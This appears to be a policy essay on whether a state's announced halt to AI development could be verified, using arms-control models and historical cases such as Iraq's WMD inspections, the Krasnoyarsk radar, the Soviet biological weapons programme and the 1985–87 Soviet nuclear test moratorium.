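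### One leader's word and the next leader's

Chinese leaders can stop a company's plans very quickly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share offering in history.

Leaders of such states can reverse their own policies quickly. China dropped most of its strict zero-Covid controls within a few weeks in December 2022, although Xi Jinping had personally championed them, and he stayed in office. A successor would have even less reason to feel bound by an earlier leader's policies, and might want to show a break with the past.

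Democracies also reverse commitments when governments change. The United States joined a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it under a new president in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Both commitments rested on presidential authority. A statute or a ratified treaty would have been harder to undo, though a president can leave some treaties without congressional approval.

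American elections happen on fixed dates, so Beijing can tell years ahead when an American promise will be most at risk. But nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when Xi will leave power, and a rival that matched his halt might have to judge his successor's intentions with almost no warning.

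## Why an honest state may still refuse inspectors

An opaque state could make up for its censored press and weak courts by letting in foreign inspectors. But a state that has really halted AI development may still have good reasons to keep them out, because they could learn things that would help its rival in a war or an arms race. If Beijing announced a halt and refused inspectors, many people in Washington would still take the refusal as proof of cheating.

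*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a transparency-security trade-off. A rival has to see enough to be sure that the inspected state is complying, and the inspected state has to be sure that the rival won't learn enough to gain by breaking the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both.

### Transparent enough

The model has two states, one that might arm and a rival that might respond. The rival begins each period by either offering a settlement of their disputes or taking a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the rival makes an offer, the other state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. If it accepts, it then decides whether to work secretly on a new weapon. The work may fail and need another try, but if it succeeds, everyone finds out.

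In Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival may get a signal before its next move that the work is continuing. Cheating can go undetected, but there are no false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results much, though a high one would make deals harder to sustain. The rival can watch a closed state only through spies, intercepted messages and satellites. If the state opens up, the rival is more likely to detect cheating but may also do better in a conflict.

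In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and the rival gives it better terms in return. If the rival detects cheating, the better terms end. A deal without inspections can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded.
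- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- S is what the two states together save by having a deal, compared with what each would get if it collapsed.
- W is how well the arming state would do once it had the weapon.
- V is how well it would do if the deal collapsed before then.

The left side is what the arming state risks by cheating. The deal ends if the work succeeds (probability λ) or if it fails and the rival detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). S is the most the rival could offer for compliance. The right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of the work.

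Suppose δ is 0.95, k is 0.1, S is 6 and W − V is 12. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the right side is 1.04 and the left side is 0.57 + 5.13τ, so the rival must detect about 9% of cheating per period. The required detection rate rises to about 40% if the chance of success is 30%, and to about 96% if it is 50%.

S and V are fixed in these figures for illustration, although both can change with λ in the full model. Coe and Vaynman also assume that λ is small, because they take a period to be short enough that the rival can react before much arming happens. Whether this holds for AI depends on how far a secret project could get before a rival noticed and responded. If a few weeks of work could produce a decisive advance, a monitoring system that reported every three months would be too slow for the model to apply.

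In the earlier examples, a rival searched to find out whether a halt was real. In this model, the risk of detection deters the other state from breaking the halt, so the rival doesn't need to trust that state's motives.

### Safe enough

If spies and satellites can't detect enough cheating, inspections can make up the difference. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. In this model, then, a short breakout time alone wouldn't make an AI halt impossible.

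Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it, and some of them may be spies. If they learn enough, the rival will do better by attacking or racing than by keeping its side of the deal. The state that owns the base can foresee this, so it refuses to let them in.

The model therefore has a second condition for a deal. The rival must get at least as much as it could by exploiting what its inspectors learned, and the arming state must get at least as much as it could by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these two minimums add up to more than there is to share, no deal is possible.

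In the example, a δ of 0.95 makes the total value of all future periods 20. Suppose a conflict would leave the rival with 12 and the arming state with 2, destroying the other 6, and the arming state would get 14 once it had the weapon. If λ is 0.1, the deal survives as long as inspections don't raise the rival's value from a conflict above about 16.9. If λ is 0.3, the ceiling is about 14.5. A higher chance that secret work succeeds therefore increases how much the rival needs to see and reduces how much the arming state can safely show.

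The trade-off is worst for opaque states, because their secrecy makes rivals want inspections and also makes inspections more dangerous to them. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, with one where the government controls the press and the armed forces run the sites. Inspectors would learn little in the first country that was not already public, but in the second they might learn about corruption, the state of the economy or splits within the army.

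China might also not want inspectors to count its chips, even if it had stopped every large training run, because the United States restricts chip sales to China. Inspectors in a Chinese data centre might discover which chips had been obtained by getting round the restrictions, and Washington could use that information to close the supply route.

A state may also refuse inspectors because it is weaker than its rivals think. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces, partly because they would have exposed its shortage of war supplies. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared the French would see that the promise was worth little. Yet Britain and the other naval powers managed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers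 could easily tell whether a shipyard was building a battleship.

Coe and Vaynman add in their appendix that, without a deal, an arming state stays closed to protect itself in a conflict. It has no need to hide its arming, because everybody already assumes that it is arming. A refusal to open up is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Suppose a rival is 40% confident that a halt is real and thinks 90% of cheats would obstruct inspectors. If only 10% of honest states would do so, obstruction should cut the rival's confidence to 7%. If 70% of honest states would do so for fear of spies, its confidence should fall only to 34%.

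### Iraq, 1991–2003

The United States misread Iraq in this way. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under UN inspection. Inspectors reported that it had decided to leave major programmes out of its first declarations that April, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment*. That summer, Saddam Hussein changed course and had the weapons destroyed in secret. He kept no records that could have proved it, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found no banned weapons, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

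Iraq truthfully said it had no weapons of mass destruction, but it had spent years obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed them because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

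The sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and an inspection would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and running his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

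Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might also be worried about its own security. Shortly before the war, the White House described how the Special Security Office tracked the inspectors' numbers, vehicles and routes. Either hidden weapons or a fear of assassins would explain this tracking.

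According to Coe and Vaynman, the American conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that analysts didn't expect to find direct evidence of new ones. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, their d was so low that finding nothing could hardly change their minds.

An international agency could report only whether a state had complied and keep everything else to itself, but both sides would have to trust it. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust such an agency.

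### Confession and control

Saddam's government had another reason not to disclose everything. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how each new admission made the end of sanctions less likely, while continued denial also kept them in place. When Iraq revealed the extent of its past programmes in 1995, including its biological weapons, American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something else.

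Iraq also tended to admit only what inspectors would have found anyway. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, a blog post that quotes a history of the inspections, gives the example of a machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing. Jafar, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another". A government that had broken an AI halt and then stopped again would face the same difficulty, because proving that it had stopped would mean revealing the breach.

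Saddam couldn't rely on his own officials to cooperate either. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but they went on acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar on the same research. Braut-Hegghammer calls these principal-agent problems, meaning that subordinates don't do what their leader wants. Someone who has spent years hiding documents may reasonably fear the consequences of producing them. If Xi ordered AI companies to open their records, a manager might still delete logs that showed an old breach or a trade secret, and foreign inspectors would have no way of knowing whether Xi had ordered the deletion.

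Iraq is an imperfect example of honest restraint because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. By then it could truthfully have made the first four of the five claims behind an announced halt, but not the fifth, that the halt would last. Inspectors in 2002 could have confirmed that Iraq had no weapons without learning whether Saddam planned to restart the programmes.

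It is also uncertain how much the fear of spies mattered. Kerr (2006) quotes a list by UN inspectors of Iraq's possible motives for concealment before 1995. The list included fear of foreign intelligence gathering and a wish to protect the suppliers of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the inspectors could not tell which motive had dominated.

In "Sanctions with Inspectors", the Iraq chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that the chief obstacle to openness was Baghdad's doubt that the United States would ever lift sanctions, even if Iraq complied. If that is right, safer inspections would not have been enough, because Iraq had little to gain by accepting them. China would have a similar worry about opening its data centres if it expected the United States to keep restricting its chip supply anyway.

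Coe and Vaynman claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, because Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Their claim depends on why the United States invaded, which scholars still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into those who think the main aim was to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and those who think it was to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect proof of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion.

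A deal can work without complete openness. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran allowed close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran could hardly have accepted a deal that opened the bases, because access might have given the United States a list of targets.

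### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology as well as the state. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, a rival needs closer monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one use will learn about many others.

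| | Few uses, kept apart from other activities | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that relied on spies and open sources |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones: almost no deals |

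Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies where close inspection is both necessary and dangerous. Of the five technologies they place there, only biological weapons have a treaty, and that treaty has serious verification problems.

Satellites and spacecraft moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, as they took on more uses and civilian craft became able to dock with other satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted they wouldn't use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Even an open democracy may be unable to prove an honest claim about a technology in the dead zone.

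Nuclear power plants look much like the first stages of a weapons programme, but they are isolated from most military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They still accepted inspections of their civilian plants, partly because Moscow could then see that West Germany was not building a bomb and would have less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so AI was not one of the 24, but their conclusion places it in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look the same unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and they expect states to refuse such inspections because AI will spread through so many military and commercial systems. This prediction comes from a theory they tested on other technologies, and it concerns limits on military AI, which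 are harder to check than some kinds of slowdown.

A cap on all large training runs would not require anyone to separate military from civilian AI, because it would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles in the interwar years, including civilian ones. This would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have meant losing cars and lorries. A cap on training would also have an economic cost, but countries could keep using the AI systems they already had.

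Such a cap would move AI up the first scale without changing its place on the second. An inspector would need to know only how much computing a data centre had devoted to one training run, but the same building might also serve banks, hospitals or the police. A training cap would therefore be similar to limits on warships, for which states relied on outside observation. For other widely used technologies, such as combat aircraft, states sometimes allowed inspections but restricted where and when they took place.

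Even an honest state may refuse to let inspectors verify a limit on AI that does AI research. An inspector would have to see what the AI was working on and how, which is the information that a company or a government most wants to protect.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states behave instead of what they build. The November pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is one such limit. They admit that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. People who fear an AI escaping human control would consider that too late.

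### Political upheaval and the choice of monitoring

Two states may accept monitoring in one year that they would have refused in another. Vaynman argues that a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can make a deal with intrusive monitoring worth the risk for rivals that had expected each other to cheat. The same events can lead countries that have trusted each other informally to hedge with a lighter agreement, in which they put their understanding in writing and add data exchanges that place little burden on them.

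In both cases, the other side only has to become less certain about whether the state has strong reasons to cheat. It doesn't need to know whether the new leader is better or worse than the old one. Vaynman treats uncertainty as greatest when a state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has strong reasons to cheat.

The United States and China are more like the rivals that expect cheating, so her argument suggests that a serious AI agreement between them would need intrusive monitoring. Upheaval in either country might make such an agreement possible. In late 1986, Soviet advisers studied Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspections.

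Her book describes an average tendency across many kinds of agreement, which may not hold for a state as closed as China. A new Chinese leader would give Washington a reason to reconsider its assumptions. But he might also be unsure of his hold on the army and the party, and so have more to fear from foreigners who could discover who opposed him. Washington might then be most willing to try an agreement with inspections just when Beijing was least willing to admit inspectors.

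## What satellites revealed and missed about Soviet compliance

The Soviet Union saw on-site inspection as a cover for espionage. In 1972 the two superpowers avoided this objection by limiting mainly what each could count from orbit. Over the next two decades, American satellites exposed one large Soviet violation but missed a much larger one.

### Limits built around what satellites could count

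The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting new silos for land-based intercontinental missiles. It also capped modern missile submarines and their launch tubes at 44 submarines and 710 tubes for the United States, and 62 and 950 for the Soviet Union. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) limited each country to two ballistic missile defence sites (later one), with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

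Both agreements left each side to check the other's compliance by national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them, but neither had to change its existing construction practices.

American officials had good reason to trust their satellites to find missile silos. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, intelligence analysts stated flatly in 1968 that the Soviet Union had built no new missile complexes in the past year, because they were sure their photographs would have shown any. In the terms used earlier, the chance of detecting a new complex, d, was close to 1.

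Other weapons were much harder to count. American negotiators wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be difficult to verify, but the Soviets refused, and the agreement left them out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so both countries could put several warheads on each missile.

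American officials considered banning tests of missiles with several warheads. In 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, concluded that no visible feature, such as weight or time of release, was distinctive enough to tell such a test from an American satellite dropping capsules of film back to Earth. John Meceda, an air force captain at the same office, argued that a ban would stop only the United States, because Congress would never pay for secret tests. So SALT I froze the number of launchers but let the number of warheads grow, much as a cap on pre-training today might leave post-training unrestricted.

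Some of the people who ran the satellites thought the negotiators expected too much of the technology. The Space Review quotes an officer who wanted a colleague on the American verification group to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do.

The two countries set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. It met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended the secrecy in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), saying it had made the exchanges fairly candid. The Carter administration said the Soviets had either stopped every activity the United States complained about or explained it satisfactorily. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, thought Carter's officials had simply accepted violations. Because the meetings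 were secret, the public had little way to judge who was right.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a nationwide missile defence, so a new one in the wrong place would be an early sign of breakout from the ABM Treaty. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they could spot incoming missiles but would be of little use for defending the interior.

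Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) reports that in September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a large radar at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar was meant to close a gap in the country's radar coverage to the north-east. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) explains the choice of site using a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff preferred to save money by building inland, with a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

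An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, which blamed the delay on cloud and the long Arctic night. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported that the satellite was on a routine sweep, which suggests that nobody was looking for a radar there. The complex was about 146 metres long and 88 metres wide, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, so it was hard to mistake for anything else once a satellite had a clear view.

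The United States could test the cover story from outside. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, instructed the US delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty and listed the objections to the story. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. It pointed towards the horizon, where missiles would appear, although a radar for tracking satellites should point higher. Few satellites would pass through its field of view, and other Soviet radars could track them better.

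The photographs showed that the radar broke the treaty, but not why Moscow had built it. In 1985 American officials feared that it would direct interceptors defending much of Soviet Asia. If Savel'yev and Detinov are right, the Soviet leadership had mostly wanted to avoid building in the Arctic. An unnamed Reagan administration specialist came close to this explanation, telling the Los Angeles Times that the treaty must have a low priority in Moscow.

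Moscow, in turn, objected to the United States replacing its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain with new ones, because the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's own territory. Washington replied that it was modernising existing radars.

In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress and several of their staff tour the Krasnoyarsk site. The visitors thought the construction was shoddy but learned little that Americans didn't already know, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*.

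By then Soviet officials had admitted to each other that the radar contradicted the treaty. But two months after the tour, six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still put "violations" in quotation marks in an internal memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed pausing work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States paused work at its radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

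American negotiators had instructions to reject any such trade, demand that the Soviets demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations, and warn that no agreement on strategic weapons was possible while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such an agreement. Work at the site stopped in October 1988, and in September 1989 Shevardnadze told the US Secretary of State, James Baker, that the station was an early-warning radar after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

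Satellites detected the radar nearly four years after the decision to build it, and the public admission came six years later. The delay in detection did little harm, because the radar was still unfinished and would have been useless for defence without a network of interceptors. If a state could break out of an AI halt within six months, detection would be too slow even if it took only a quarter of that time.

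### A weapons programme inside civilian institutes

In 1972 the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme.

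Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes also did real work on vaccines and medicines. Soviet scientists hoped to use genetic engineering to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including those of the defence, agriculture and health ministries, as well as a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Estimates of the peak workforce range from about 30,000 to about 60,000 people, partly because some cover only Biopreparat and others cover the whole programme.

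At least seven or eight of the sites were factories that would start making weapons only if a major war seemed near. Leitenberg says that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Until then, a satellite would have photographed ordinary-looking industrial plants, because a fermenter for growing anthrax can stand in the same sort of building as one for making vaccine.

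In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found their account plausible. The dispute lasted until the early 1990s, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible and a team of outside scientists traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

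The rest of the evidence was thin. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the programme, which describes American intelligence on it in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", and only a little better in the 1980s. Because the chance of detection was so small, Washington could conclude almost nothing from the lack of clear photographic evidence.

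Moscow couldn't easily check American restraint either, and the United States made the problem worse. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but a double agent kept feeding Soviet intelligence false reports that it continued in secret. Senior American officials learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the reports may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. In 2014, after interviews with former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme.

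### The defectors, the denials and the unfinished visits

In late October 1989, within days of Shevardnadze's speech about the radar, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and had been allowed to travel to France on business. He gave Western governments a first-hand description of the work, which satellites could not provide. The following March, Britain and the United States formally asked Moscow to end the programme.

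Gorbachev denied that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents prove that he knew about it, and British and American leaders and officials raised the matter with his government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In 1986 Soviet leaders had begun discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. By the time of the denials, the Soviet government had admitted to the Krasnoyarsk radar and let American inspectors into its missile bases. Shevardnadze had presented the admission about the radar as proof that the government now admitted its mistakes, but it covered only a violation that the United States had already photographed.

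Under pressure, the Soviets let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek (then Kanatzhan Alibekov), the organisation's first deputy director, helped hide the evidence beforehand. The visitors saw equipment for testing airborne germs and left convinced that the Soviet programme was offensive, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. That December, Alibek joined a return visit to American sites, which he later said persuaded him that the United States really had given up its programme.

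Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a much broader account than Pasechnik could, because he had helped run all of Biopreparat. But Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cautions that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about the highest-level decisions. For example, Alibek said the Soviets had prepared long-range missiles to carry germs, but Leitenberg found no evidence that they had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

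Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. In September, after more defections, Britain and the United States said the work was continuing. They got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, agreeing to allow visits to its military biological sites.

The three countries visited some non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians insisted on seeing Western ones too, including a plant owned by the drug company Pfizer, and American companies worried about their trade secrets. The governments never agreed on rules for the military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996.

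Western aid provided access that the Trilateral Statement had not. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which let American and European staff see what the sites were doing. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet Union had only a defensive programme.

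### Why one violation was easier to see

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biological weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet decision | September 1979 | End of 1971 |
| First strong evidence abroad | July 1983, from a satellite | October 1989, from a defector |
| Public admission | October 1989 | 1992 |
| Decision to evidence | Nearly 4 years | Nearly 18 years |
| Evidence to admission | Just over 6 years | 2 to 3 years |

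The radar needed a huge antenna to do its job. The biological programme was much larger in total, but it didn't need any unusually large buildings, so its managers could divide the work among dozens of institutes.

Smaller radars caused disputes even under the ABM Treaty. The United States accused the Soviets of illegally moving two of them to an electronics plant near Gomel. American officials visited the plant in December 1987, but in 1988 they still complained that Moscow had not properly accounted for a third small radar, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. A secret AI training run is more like the large radar than the biological programme unless its operators can split it among several sites.

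The Krasnoyarsk radar's shape let outsiders test the Soviet cover story. A radar for tracking satellites should have pointed higher, and a good photograph showed that this one didn't. A vaccine institute that also makes weapons need not look any different from one that doesn't. Similarly, an AI data centre's appearance need not reveal what it is used for, even if it is as big as the radar.

Civilian cover also protected the programme from visitors. Members of Congress who visited Krasnoyarsk could see which way the radar faced, but visitors to a Biopreparat site had to judge whether equipment was for vaccines or weapons, after their hosts had had time to clean up. Real civilian work gave the hosts an innocent explanation for most of what they showed.

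The biological programme had so many insiders that it should have been hard to keep secret. If 30,000 people had worked in it from 1975, when the convention took effect, until Pasechnik left, they would have put in about 440,000 person-years before a senior insider exposed it to the West. At that rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would go nearly 1,500 years without such a defection.

That figure is only a rough warning. Most Soviet staff knew little beyond their own laboratory, and few could travel. Chinese AI researchers have more contact with foreigners, and a larger share of a small team would probably understand what the project was for. But a government that wanted to hide a project could choose its staff carefully and keep them at home. Pasechnik got out only because his government had let him go abroad.

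## How the Soviet Union came to admit foreign inspectors

The Soviet Union let American seismologists work near its main nuclear test site, and then let American inspectors into its missile bases, while it was still hiding its biological weapons programme. The move to admit foreigners began with an announced halt to nuclear testing, the closest historical parallel to an announced AI slowdown.

### Nineteen months without a test

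On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader that March, at first promised a halt of about five months. He extended it four times, and it lasted nearly 19 months.

In March 1986 Gorbachev said the Soviet halt to nuclear testing would continue for as long as the United States did not test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet government declared itself free of its commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). It did not resume testing, however, and in May Gorbachev extended the halt again.

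The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986) reports that by December Moscow had counted 24 American tests since the halt began, four of which Washington had not announced. Moscow said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February. By mid-September it had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That is about one every 13 days, close to its rate before the halt.

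### Why Washington refused to match it

American officials hardly disputed that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. In April 1986 a White House spokesman said the Soviets had been preparing for some time to resume, which implied that they had stopped. Time reported that instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground explosions.

Officials doubted that the halt would last. In a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House said that the Soviets had broken an earlier halt in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. The history was less one-sided than that, because President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing at the end of 1959, although it waited until the Soviets had resumed. Some also suspected that the timing suited Moscow. The British newsletter *Soviet Analyst* reported a NATO view that the Soviets had finished testing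 warheads for two new land-based missiles before the halt began. If so, the halt was real, but the Soviets gave up little by it.

Washington's other reason, unrelated to Soviet honesty, was that it wanted to keep testing. A presidential directive in the Reagan Library stated that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In August 1985 Reagan said the United States would join a permanent ban only once it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). That December, as part of his missile defence programme, the United States exploded a device in Nevada designed to turn a nuclear blast into an X-ray beam that could destroy missiles.

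Gorbachev's offers of inspection suggest that doubt about Soviet compliance was not the main reason the United States kept testing. In December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Reagan, who had refused to discuss a test ban, proposed that experts from both sides meet to talk about verification, but he did not stop testing. When Moscow repeated its offer of inspections a year later, the White House replied that testing was necessary to keep American weapons safe, reliable and effective. Gorbachev's first offer was vague, and nobody can be sure what access he would have allowed. But if doubt about compliance had been the main obstacle, Washington would at least have had a reason to find out.

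For the Reagan administration, the gain from matching a real halt (G) seems to have been negative, so better detection could not have changed its decision. Similarly, if Washington refused to match a Chinese AI halt, Beijing could not conclude from this that Washington disbelieved the announcement.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations near each country's main test site. Its partner was the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, got his government's approval in six days. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there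 were three, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in their Russian-language history *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, write that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. They think the Chernobyl reactor disaster, a month before the agreement on the project, made Gorbachev's wish to end testing more convincing abroad.

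The seismic waves from an underground explosion carry more of their energy at high frequencies than those from an earthquake. To pick up faint signals, the teams chose sites on granite and lowered instruments down boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the three stations could detect and locate explosions at the test site as small as about 10 tons of TNT, roughly 1/1,500 of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

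A country could muffle a secret test by setting off the bomb in a large cavern. In September 1987 the Soviets fired three chemical charges of 10 or 20 tons, meant to resemble a muffled nuclear test of one kiloton (1,000 tons). The stations recorded all three clearly, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Charles Archambeau, who led the seismic research, concluded that instruments could detect a muffled one-kiloton test near the site over an area of more than 3 million square kilometres. Signals from an earthquake south of New Zealand appeared on the recordings just before those from one of the blasts, and the scientists could easily tell the two apart.

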